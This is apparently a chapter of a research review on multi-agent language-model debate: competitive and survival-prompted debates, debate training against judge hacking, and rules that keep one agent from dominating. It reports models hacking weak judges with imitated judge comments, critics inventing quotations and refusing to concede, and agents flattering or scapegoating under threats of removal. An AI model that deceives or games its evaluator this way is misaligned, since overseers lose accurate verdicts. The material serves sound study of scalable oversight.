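Irving and colleagues' proposal relies on debaters having an incentive to find errors, which most of the debaters described so far lacked because they had nothing to win. Competition could improve their answers, but so could other changes that come with it. A critic gives the judge more text to read, and an opponent that looks for weak points produces harder cases to learn from. To show that competition itself helps, a researcher has to compare the contest with a version that has similar text and cases but no winner.

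Researchers have made agents compete by telling them that only one can win and by training them with rewards that one agent can gain only at the other's expense.

### Agents told that only one will survive

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) used instructions alone to make models compete. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 worked on the same task for several rounds, and each read all the earlier proposals. In the competitive version, the researchers told the agents that the discussion was a zero-sum game with a single winner and warned that the loser would "be removed from the platform". They also told the agents that completing the task came first.

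Another model rated each response from 0 to 4 for four behaviors: puffery (inflated claims about the agent's own proposal), inflammatory language, aggressiveness toward opponents, and flattery. The over-competition score is the average of the four ratings. In one task, the agents answered difficult search questions with definite answers. In the others, they wrote research proposals and short persuasive essays, which have no single right answer, so the researchers had a model check their factual claims against search results. A factuality score of 1 means every claim was true.

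| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Competitive debate | Competitive debate with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions, accuracy | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Search questions, over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals, factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research proposals, over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Essays, factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Essays, over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

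Competition made the agents boast more and get more facts wrong, especially on tasks with no right answer. Puffery in the research proposals rose from 0.74 to 2.62. The essays drifted off topic in 80.7% of cases, compared with 14.7% in ordinary debate, though the research proposals drifted slightly less often under competition. The 4-point loss on search questions is much weaker evidence of harm than the drops in factuality.

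The ratings probably exaggerate how badly the agents behaved, because the definition of aggressiveness includes presenting an opponent's ideas as incomplete or inferior, which an honest critic often has to do.

The fair judge scored every proposal after each round and gave advice on improving it. This reduced the competitive behavior and restored some of the lost factuality, but accuracy on the search questions fell by half. Ma and colleagues suggest that the feedback made the agents' answers converge and discouraged the guesses that hard searches require. The scoring instructions may also have contributed to the drop, because the judge had to estimate how accurate an answer was likely to be and gave one of its four scores for the confidence the answer showed.

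A biased judge that always praised the same agent led to more flattery, especially from Gemini, Grok and Claude. When the agents instead voted on which proposal was worst, aggressiveness in the research proposals fell from 1.59 to 0.31. But their votes became more tactical, with the rating for scapegoating (criticizing another agent to avoid elimination) rising from 0.04 in the first round to 0.48 in the third.

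The threat in this experiment existed only in the prompt, and the models learned nothing from winning or losing. The experiment shows how agents respond to talk of survival, which may differ from how they would learn to behave if they were rewarded for winning.

### Training a generator against a critic

An early experiment gave some reason to think that training models to persuade a judge improves the judge's accuracy only when they have an opponent. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points, while training a consultant to persuade the judge unopposed did not help. The judge couldn't see the story under discussion, so it depended on the debaters for evidence.

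*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by researchers at Google DeepMind in August 2026, uses mathematics problems that the judge can read in full. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model writes many responses, another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The model can learn to get high scores without doing the task well, which is called reward hacking, or judge hacking when the scores come from a judge.

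In each debate, a generator writes a solution to a problem, and a critic writes a critique of it. A weaker judge reads both and decides whether the generator's final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times, and the generator's reward is the share of votes in its favor. If the generator gets six votes, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so each agent can gain only what the other loses.

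The generator and critic are the same model with different instructions, and training updates it in both roles. Training never changes the judge, which on its own solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The trained model started slightly below that but soon overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

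| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Verified correct answers | 77.3% |

Training on verified answers shows roughly what a perfect judge would achieve. Using the unrounded scores, debate recovered this much of the gap between the ordinary judge and that ideal:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

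The 45% figure is uncertain because the top score, from training with verified answers, comes from a single run. If another such run had peaked one point higher, the same improvement would have closed only 37% of the gap. The 2-point improvement is better supported, since it is based on four debate runs and three runs without a critic. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they concede that this overstates the certainty because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

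### Why lasting accuracy matters more than the peak

The researchers could identify the peak only because they had the correct answers. A developer who trains a model to do open-ended research doesn't have them, so they can't tell which saved version is best. They can't rely on the judge's approval either, because without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall. A developer who trained for as long as the reward improved would have ended up with a worse model. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly and then stayed near its peak.

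To see whether the judge could still tell right solutions from wrong ones, the researchers calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a judge that makes no mistakes and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right solutions that the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions that it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts.

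Suppose a generator writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are right. Early in training, the judge accepts 62 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.73. Later, the generator still solves 70 problems but has learned to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 69 of the right solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.66 to 0.96, while the MCC falls to 0.20.

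In the runs without a critic, the generator similarly learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or the absent critic. These appeared in about 90% of its responses when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also declared problems flawed and took unjustified shortcuts. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

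With a critic, the generator still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other hacking behaviors. The judge kept working through the solution and the critique step by step, and its MCC stayed stable for much longer.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. To keep the two roles in balance, the researchers cut the learning rate (how much each update changes the model) to a quarter. They used only half of each batch to train the generator. A run without a critic at the same reduced pace would show to what extent debate prevented judge hacking rather than just delaying it.

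Judge hacking also seems to spread easily from one problem to another. When the researchers trained models on only 20% of the problems, the model that learned from verified answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The gap was smaller for the model that learned from the judge. The researchers suggest this is because the judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

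### A critic that wins by writing at length

These results depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Longer arguments had a modest effect in Ko and colleagues' experiment, where no model was being trained to exploit that effect.

The researchers' summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also reports that the generator's accuracy collapsed in these runs. When a critic wins against every solution, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so training no longer favors correct ones.

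The critic has an advantage because it can read the solution and tailor its attack, while the generator has to prepare for every possible attack. The researchers therefore penalized critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The limit didn't apply to the critic's private reasoning, which neither the generator nor the judge could see. All three limits led to similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, however, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, though the generator's accuracy held up.

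The limits may also cut out useful objections. A critic can point out a wrong multiplication in one sentence but may need a page to explain why a plausible proof fails in a special case. A developer who doesn't know the answers can still tell that something is wrong if a critic wins almost every debate, but would find it much harder to notice that a word limit had kept a good objection from the judge.

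The researchers think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the debaters. Competition helped in their experiment, but only after they changed the rules to stop one side from winning by length.

### What the critic learned

In most runs, the critic's instructions were to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but later it almost never conceded, because it got no reward when the judge accepted a solution. Training produced the same behavior when the instructions were to present the strongest case against every solution. In both cases the critic found some real gaps in the generator's reasoning, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

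The reward also overrode an instruction to the generator to give wrong final answers. Under this instruction, the generator's accuracy started much lower but recovered to a similar peak, with or without a critic, so the contest wasn't necessary for the recovery. Solving the problem was probably an easier way to win the judge's approval than defending a deliberate mistake. A model that had learned to deceive during its earlier training might be harder to correct.

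The summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* argues that a dishonest critic is acceptable because users see only the generator's first response after training, so the critic matters only through its effect on that response. The summary compares the critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of guilt. But it also reports that the critic often failed to argue that well, demanding in capital letters that the judge reject a solution for its catastrophic flaws. Such a critique gives the generator little reason to fix a real error.

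In a separate test, the researchers trained only the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well when they used the correct answers to reward it, but it improved slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. Even a critic that identifies right answers better than the judge, like the successful ones that Elasky and colleagues tested, may therefore struggle to convince the judge.

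A weaker judge made the critic behave worse. With the judge's private reasoning turned off and its response limited to fewer than 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator rebut the critic kept the judge's verdicts more accurate and raised the generator's accuracy almost to the level it reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations.

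With the normal judge, a rebuttal gave no advantage. Elasky and colleagues found the same, though their models weren't training during the debates. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post on that kind of experiment, cautions that rebuttals could still be useful in training. The results with the weakened judge support this.

### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026. They too trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticize solutions in front of a weaker judge. The model became more accurate at solving problems, but as a critic it learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

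Both can happen together because the generator can learn from a biased judge as long as right solutions still do better than wrong ones. Suppose 70% of solutions are right, and a forceful critic persuades the judge to reject 90% of the right ones and 98% of the wrong ones. The judge is then correct only 36% of the time. But it still accepts 10% of right solutions and only 2% of wrong ones, so training favors right solutions. If the critic became slightly more persuasive and the judge rejected everything, this difference would disappear. The DeepMind runs without word limits may have ended this way.

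The DeepMind researchers consider task difficulty an important difference. Wells and colleagues' model, Qwen3-30B, could solve most of the problems in their dataset before training. The researchers think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which left it room to improve. The DeepMind model worked on harder problems without its reasoning cut short, and had to learn both to solve them and to criticize solutions. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them kept the judge reliable. The word limits may also have helped.

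Wells and colleagues' result is still encouraging for developers who want only a better generator, but less so for anyone who wants to use the full debate to check a model's answers after training, because such checks depend on the judge's verdicts.

### Training the critic or leaving it alone

A critic can help by raising criticisms the judge wouldn't have thought of, or by adapting as the generator finds new ways to win. Only the second requires a contest in which both sides improve.

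In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment varied the strength of the generator and the critic separately by selecting responses instead of training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged every combination. The researchers could then simulate a stronger generator by choosing solutions that did well with the judge, and a stronger critic by choosing critiques that hurt the solutions most.

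The method is called best-of-*n*. It draws *n* responses at random from the pool, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the pool contains *N* responses and a response ranks *r*th from the bottom, the chance of choosing it is

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above *r*, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With 50 solutions and 10 draws, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% if there is only one random draw. Increasing *n* applies more pressure to win, much as further training would.

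The test used 28 questions from three sets: programming problems, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. On the programming problems, solutions chosen to please the judge were less accurate when there was no critic. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Choosing the most damaging of 10 critiques barely changed accuracy further on any set. A rebuttal raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Selecting the best rebuttals again added little.

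To check whether the extra text explained the improvement, the researchers gave generators working without a critic as many additional thinking tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs. Criticism therefore seems to help with programming and puzzles for reasons beyond the added length, but competing against a critic that also improves had no detectable further benefit.

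The experiment could have missed a small benefit. It used few questions because each one needed more than 50,000 responses and cost about $500. Choosing the strongest critiques also left fewer to average over, so the estimates were noisier where the critic was strongest. The critics had no private reasoning, and they often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them.

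The DeepMind experiment suggests the opposite. Its preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic, and the researchers conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the generator. The two results may be compatible. Best-of-*n* can only choose among responses the model already writes, and it treats each question separately. Training can turn a rare trick into a habit that works on every question, as it did with the imitated judge's comments. A fixed critic may therefore be good enough for best-of-*n* but fall behind a generator that is being trained. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that stronger critics may become useful only once the generator has learned to exploit the ordinary one.

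### A legal test of the contest alone

In *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, Kim (2026) tried to isolate the effect of competition during training. A student model drafted a legal argument, an earlier copy of the same model attacked it, and the student received a reward if its argument survived. Software checked both sides' citations so that neither could win by inventing a case. A control model had a similar amount of training in the same setup, but without a live opponent or a reward for surviving. Both models had difficult cases to learn from, so any difference between them should have come from the competition.

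In a blind comparison of the two systems' arguments, an independent model chose the competitively trained model 28 times and the control 29 times, with nine ties, which gave the trained model a win rate of 49%. Kim then made the opponent stronger by updating it after each round of training, and the two systems won 32 times each.

In an early test on 18 cases, the competitively trained model's arguments appeared to hold up about 29% better under attack than the control's. On 29 cases, the advantage disappeared. The competitive model scored 0.051 and the control 0.058, and 28 cases were ties.

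These samples are too small to show that competition has no effect. With 57 decided comparisons, the first result is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 62%. Kim calls the study underpowered and proposes repeating it with at least five training runs per condition and a second subject.

The reward also had a flaw that may matter more than the sample size. It compared the citations in an argument with those in a reference answer and was supposed to count how many survived the opponent's attack. But a good opponent cites law that supports the other side, which the reference answer doesn't contain. The attack therefore had almost no effect on the score, which mostly measured how many of the reference answer's citations the student had included. The student may have had little reason to prepare for the opponent. The null result is good evidence against this reward, but weaker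 evidence against competition in general.

### Incentives that a model fails to learn

Even when a game rewards honesty in theory, training may not find the honest strategy. Guan and Hou (2026) tested this in *When Debate Fails* with prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. A prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then chooses the claim it thinks the estimator is most wrong about, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough to check.

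The estimator has to assign a probability to every smaller claim, so the prover can't win just by hiding an error in one that is hard to refute. In Guan and Hou's version, the estimator's penalty is the squared difference between its probability and the claim's truth value (1 or 0). If it gives a false claim a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.81, compared with 0.36 for a probability of 0.6. In theory, honest provers do better if the estimator is well calibrated and small changes in its probabilities don't overturn the main claim.

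Guan and Hou trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model to play these roles in debates about long stories. Training did not make the debates reliably truthful. The agents either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges with no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way training adjusts a model.

That explanation is plausible, because the theory describes agents that play near-perfect strategies and doesn't cover how agents would learn them. But the model was very small for the task. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, and the software recorded the missing score as a perfect zero. A larger model might learn strategies that this one couldn't represent, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method is flawed or the model was too weak.

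### Cooperative training in which one agent does the work

One agent can also come to dominate when the agents aren't competing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a team with a planner and a solver. The planner breaks a mathematics problem into steps and comments on progress, and the solver does the calculations. They take turns and receive the same reward if the final answer is correct, so neither gains from the other's mistakes. Both run on the same model, so a difference in ability can't explain why one would take over.

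After training, the planner did nearly all the work. On a question about how many ways the letters of ELLIPSE can be arranged, the planner accounted for the repeated L but not the second E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The solver replied with a blank message, the planner ended the discussion, and the solver repeated 2,520. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. When the researchers trained the team differently, the planner asked which letters were repeated, and the solver found both pairs and reached the right answer.

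Zhang and colleagues call an agent that contributes almost nothing a lazy agent. They trace the problem to a step in the training formula that divides each exchange's effect by its number of turns. The purpose was to stop long exchanges from counting for more than short ones. But it also changes how much each turn counts:

effect of a turn on training = unadjusted effect / number of turns

Suppose a blank reply leads to the correct answer after two turns, while a useful reply to the same message leads to it after four. If the unadjusted effects are equal, each turn counts for 1/2 in the short exchange and 1/4 in the long one, so training increases the chance of the blank reply twice as strongly as that of the useful one.

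Zhang and colleagues write that short exchanges also receive a smaller penalty when the answer is wrong. Under their formula the penalty is actually larger, because it is divided by fewer turns. The bias therefore favors short exchanges only when the answer is right, which may be enough to matter on problems the model usually solves. Consistent with this explanation, they found that exchanges with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than the others in the first 20 training steps.

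The researchers measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message and calculating how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. Both agents' messages had influence before training, but during training the solver's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew.

The table gives the scores of a seven-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

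| Version of the team | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0% |
| After ordinary joint training | 74.4% |
| Ordinary training, with instructions to avoid trivial replies | 75.6% |
| Revised training | 78.4% |

The first three scores differ by at most six problems, which could easily be chance, so they show no clear benefit or harm from ordinary training. The revised method's lead of 17 problems over the untrained team is more convincing.

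The revised method removes the division by the number of turns and adds a small reward for influence. A single message can seem influential because of its wording, so the researchers average the influence of similar messages from different attempts. The method also trains the solver to discard misleading earlier work and start again. When the researchers put the division back, the score on a set of olympiad problems fell from 52.3% to 47.9%. Without the reward for influence, it fell to 45.3%.

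A single model trained alone on the same kind of problem is a stricter comparison than the untrained team. Across seven sets of problems, the single model averaged 55.1%, the ordinary team 52.0% and the revised team 58.4%. Some of these sets are very small, including one with 30 problems, where one more correct solution raises the score by over 3 points. That set counts as much in the average as a set with hundreds of problems. Still, the revised team also led with smaller and larger versions of the model.

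Rewarding debaters for influence could create a new kind of dominance, because a misleading message can change the next reply as much as a helpful one. The revised method reduces this risk by weighting influence one tenth as much as the correctness of the final answer.

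## Ways to keep one agent from dominating

Most proposed remedies for dominance change the rules of the debate rather than the models. Each targets one source of influence, such as the label on an answer, the answer's place in the order, or the rule for deciding the result.

### Hiding who wrote which answer

In most peer debates, the prompt tells an agent which response is its own and which came from a peer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed these labels in *When Identity Skews Debate*. They showed each agent its own previous response and its peer's in random order, both as the opinions of unnamed agents. This needs no training or extra model calls.

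They measured the effect in cases where an agent and its peer had given different answers. Conformity is how often the agent then switches to the peer's answer, and obstinacy is how often it keeps its own. As in their earlier model of debate, an agent gives each answer a weight and adds to it after reading a response, but here it may add more for a peer's response than for its own:

conformity − obstinacy = [(*a*ₚ − *a*ₛ) + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₛ)] / *T*

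The agent starts with a weight of *a*ₚ on the peer's answer and *a*ₛ on its own. It then adds *w*ₚ for the response labeled as the peer's and *w*ₛ for the one labeled as its own, which brings the total weight to *T*. If it starts with 4 on the peer's answer and 6 on its own, then adds 3 for the peer's response and 1 for its own, both answers have a weight of 7. The agent is then as likely to switch as to stay, although it started with more confidence in its own answer. If it can't tell which response is its own and adds 2 for each, its own answer stays ahead by 8 to 6.

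When the agents are identical, the first difference in the formula averages zero, because each agent is equally likely to hold the answer that both find more plausible. Conformity and obstinacy should therefore be about equal without labels. The table shows the results on medical exam questions.

| Model | Conformity, labels | Obstinacy, labels | Conformity, no labels | Obstinacy, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
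| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 54.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.4% | 48.6% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9% | 27.4% | 49.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0% | 19.2% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 61.8% | 38.2% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

Across five models and four tests, labels showing whose answer was whose pushed agents toward their peers in 18 of 20 cases. The prompt may explain part of this. In the labeled version, the agent saw its own opinion first and its peer's second, followed by an instruction to consider "these agents' opinions". That most naturally means the other agents' opinions, so an agent that favored its peer was partly following instructions. Batra and colleagues used a different prompt and found that agents preferred whichever response was labeled as their own. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the wording, but removing the labels should reduce it either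 way.

With Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, hiding the labels made right agents 64.3% less likely to adopt a peer's wrong answer, but wrong agents only 14.9% less likely to adopt a right one. Even so, overall accuracy hardly changed in the three language models Choi and colleagues checked. They prove that accuracy shouldn't be expected to rise in their mathematical model of debate, but that model gives right answers no advantage over wrong ones, which doesn't fit the Qwen result. Accuracy may also have hardly changed because the agents already agreed on most questions, so the labels affected few final answers.

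Labels can also help an agent keep a correct answer. The researchers examined five cases in which a Llama agent kept a correct answer with labels but abandoned it without them. In four of these cases, the agent without labels gave every response equal weight and settled on the wrong one.

A larger concern is that anonymity hides expertise. In one test, some agents played a doctor and others a general assistant. Removing the labels cut how often agents adopted the doctor's answer from 52% to 35%, and the assistant's from 64% to 43%, a drop of about a third for each. But the "doctor" was about as accurate as the assistant, so this test doesn't measure what a group loses when it can't identify a real expert. In Pappu and colleagues' experiments, teams did better on most benchmarks when they knew who the expert was, and anonymity would remove that information.

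Hiding an agent's name doesn't remove everything that makes it persuasive. In Ko and colleagues' study, the deciding agent had no information about which models its peers were built on, but more capable models still influenced it more.

### Changing the order of the answers

Answers shown without names still have to appear in some order. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran debates in which ten agents answered a question, read one another's responses and revised once. All the agents wrote at the same time, so an agent's position was its place in the list that the others read.

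When the researchers put the correct responses last, accuracy rose by an average of 7.8 points across nine models and three tests. This shows how much order matters, but it isn't a practical method because it requires the answer key. When the right answer is unknown, they propose having software sort the responses by how many other agents gave the same answer, from fewest to most. If six agents answer A, B, A, C, A and C, the new order is B, C, C, A, A, A. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points, less than a third of the gain from putting the correct responses last.

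The table shows accuracy on logic puzzles for four of the models.

| Model | Vote, no debate | Debate, fixed order | Debate, most common answer last | Debate, correct answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2% | 70.4% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 86.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.4% | 87.2% | 89.2% | 90.4% |

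The usable method most helped two models that debate had made worse, but even with it, both scored below a vote. Across all the tests, though, the method beat a vote in 21 of 27 comparisons.

Sorting answers by popularity makes their order favor the majority. In the invented debate about a price that rises and falls by 20%, the two "unchanged" answers would move to the end of the list, and C's correct calculation would be in a weaker position as well as outnumbered.

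A response's position in the reading order can matter a great deal. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues collected 40 right and 40 wrong responses to each of three questions and changed the order in which an agent read them. When the agent read all 40 responses on one side first, about 20 on the other side were enough to shift the results by 50%. Later responses had more influence, whether right or wrong.

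*When Order Matters* (2026) found the opposite in debates where agents speak one after another. The first speaker had the most influence, and accuracy fell when a strong agent spoke after weaker ones. The two results are compatible because the formats differ. In a simultaneous debate, all the responses exist before any agent reads them, and the last one is the most recent text in the prompt. In a sequential debate, the first message can shape all the later ones. Putting the best agent last would therefore help it in a simultaneous debate but weaken it in a sequential one.

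Judges can favor the first speaker too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the effect doesn't always last. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that in debates between agents with political roles, the first speaker shifted everyone's stated attitudes early on, but the shift had mostly gone by the closing remarks.

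The simplest remedy is to shuffle the order of responses, so that the same agent doesn't have the best position in every debate. This did not make Zhang and colleagues' debates significantly more accurate than a fixed order, since some response still has to come last each time.

### Letting agents interrupt or stay silent

An agent that speaks first can also build a long argument on a mistake before anyone responds. In *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate*, Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues (2026) tested a way to stop this by letting listeners interrupt. The speaker writes a whole message, but the software reveals it one sentence at a time. After each sentence, every listener states its current answer, chooses whether to interrupt and rates how urgent it is to speak, from 0 to 9. The agent with the most urgent request speaks next, and the others never see the rest of the interrupted message. If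 no agent wants to speak, the turn passes in silence. After 500 tokens have been revealed, the majority of the agents' current answers becomes the result.

Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 1,000 exam questions that the model had answered correctly only some of the time. The researchers chose the starting answers so that one or two agents began with a wrong answer, and kept those answers the same in every version of the debate. In the dynamic version, speaking order depended on urgency, but agents could not interrupt each other.

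| Starting answers | Fixed order | Dynamic order | With interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent wrong | 68.7% | 73.8% | 79.2% |
| Two agents wrong | 37.2% | 43.7% | 49.5% |

The fixed order is a weak comparison because the agents that were wrong always spoke first. The gap of 5 to 6 points between dynamic order and interruption is more informative, but the interruption version also lets agents reconsider after every sentence, which takes many more model calls.

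A vote on the starting answers is a stricter standard. When one agent is wrong, the other two share the right answer, so a vote would be right every time, and the best debate loses 20.8% of these questions. When two agents share a wrong answer, a vote would always be wrong, and the best debate gets 49.5% right. Debate with interruption therefore beats a vote only if wrong majorities make up at least this share of the questions on which the agents split two to one:

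20.8 / (20.8 + 49.5) = 30%

The figure for the fixed order is 46%. Interruption makes debate worthwhile in more situations, but debate can still lead a group to abandon a right answer it already has.

Most interruptions changed nobody's answer. When two agents started out wrong, 15.2% of interruptions led to a correction and 7.1% to a harmful flip. When one agent started out wrong, 12.2% led to a correction and 5.2% to a harmful flip. Interruptions by agents with the right answer worked best early in the debate. Between 300 and 349 tokens, interruptions by agents with the wrong answer were more likely to succeed.

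Free interruption could itself favor a forceful agent. Agents rate their own urgency, and Kimura and colleagues did not check whether high ratings go with correct answers. An agent that always gave itself a 9 would speak very often, and each interruption would delete the rest of its opponent's argument. The instructions tell agents to raise their urgency if they can correct an error, if little text remains or if they disagree with the apparent majority. Under these rules, a lone dissenter has good reason to interrupt whether it is right or has mistaken a correct statement for an error.

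The experiment couldn't reveal this problem, because all three agents were copies of one model with the same instructions. Kimura and colleagues assigned the agents no personalities and propose testing them in future work, although Live Science's *Scientists made AI agents ruder* credits the results partly to personality traits such as extraversion. A group that included one unusually assertive model would be a better test. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) studies how to train agents to interrupt and examines why an untrained agent does so too early. That tendency suggests that self-rated urgency needs an outside check.

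### Responding to a specific peer

In an ordinary peer debate, an agent can revise its answer without examining anyone's reasoning. TrueMAD, a method from *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026), adds a step to prevent this. Before the agents revise, each writes separate advice to every other agent about that agent's current response. The adviser can support the reasoning, point out an error, suggest an improvement or ask a question. The recipient then sees all the responses and the advice, and can reject the advice when it revises.

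In the price debate, A and B would each have to write to C about its multiplication, and C would have to write to each of them about the claim that the percentages cancel. The two wrong agents could still each send C a mistaken objection, but they couldn't outvote C without addressing its calculation.

The method requires many extra messages. With four agents, each round of advice adds 12 messages. A debate with five rounds of answers has four rounds of advice, so it needs 48 messages on top of the 20 answers.

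To check whether the extra text alone could explain the improvement, Bao and colleagues ran two controls with the same number of additional messages. In one, the messages were general notes on the group's responses, and in the other, each agent criticized its own response. The table shows the agents' average accuracy with Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

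| Method | AIME | GPQA Diamond | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 29.8% | 54.1% | 77.9% |
| Debate with general notes | 31.5% | 56.4% | 77.1% |
| Debate with self-criticism | 33.3% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| TrueMAD | 35.4% | 58.0% | 79.3% |

TrueMAD scored on average 3.6 points higher than ordinary debate and 2.6 points higher than debate with general notes, so extra computation may account for about a point of the gain. The final vote improved by 3.5 points. Telling agents to engage critically with their peers, without the advice step, changed little. TrueMAD also raised two other models' AIME scores by about 4 points each.

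The separate results are less certain than the average. The AIME set had only 90 problems, and scores on it varied by 1 to 2.5 points between runs. Each method also started from its own set of first answers, so some groups may have started with better ones. The researchers didn't compare TrueMAD with a simple vote that used as many model calls.

The advantage over ordinary debate grew to 7.1 points on questions that at least half the agents initially got wrong. A lone agent with the right answer was also more likely to persuade a peer. The method therefore seems to help in the situations where a majority is most likely to override a correct agent.

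Advising on only some responses would take less compute, but Bao and colleagues leave that to future work. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) takes a related approach to blind conformity by training a separate controller to choose which peers' opinions each agent reads.

### Choosing how the group decides

The decision rule also affects how much influence one agent has. Under a consensus rule, agents discuss one solution until enough of them accept it, so an agent that proposes the first draft can shape the result. If the agents vote instead, competing solutions can remain available until the end.

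*Voting or Consensus?* compared seven decision rules while keeping the rest of the debate the same. Three required agreement from a majority, a supermajority or all of the agents. The other four were a simple vote, a ranking of the solutions, a division of up to 25 points among them, and approval voting, in which an agent could support as many solutions as it liked. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of debates because agents often approved everything.

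The table shows average scores for groups of three Llama 3 8B agents, leaving out approval voting. The first three tests mainly require knowledge, and the last three require reasoning about a text or combining several facts.

| Test | One agent | Voting rules | Consensus rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
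| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

*Voting or Consensus?* recommends consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. It suggests that repeated checks catch factual errors, while voting lets agents explore several lines of reasoning. The evidence for voting on reasoning tasks comes almost entirely from two tests, since the two methods did equally well on StrategyQA. On knowledge tasks, consensus led by 1 to 5 points, but results often varied by 2 to 4 points between runs.

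Consensus debates also took fewer rounds than voting debates, 1.42 on average compared with 3.38, but agents in the voting debates couldn't vote until they had talked for three rounds. The two kinds of debate therefore differed in length as well as in how they ended. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, requiring panels of judges to agree lowered their accuracy.

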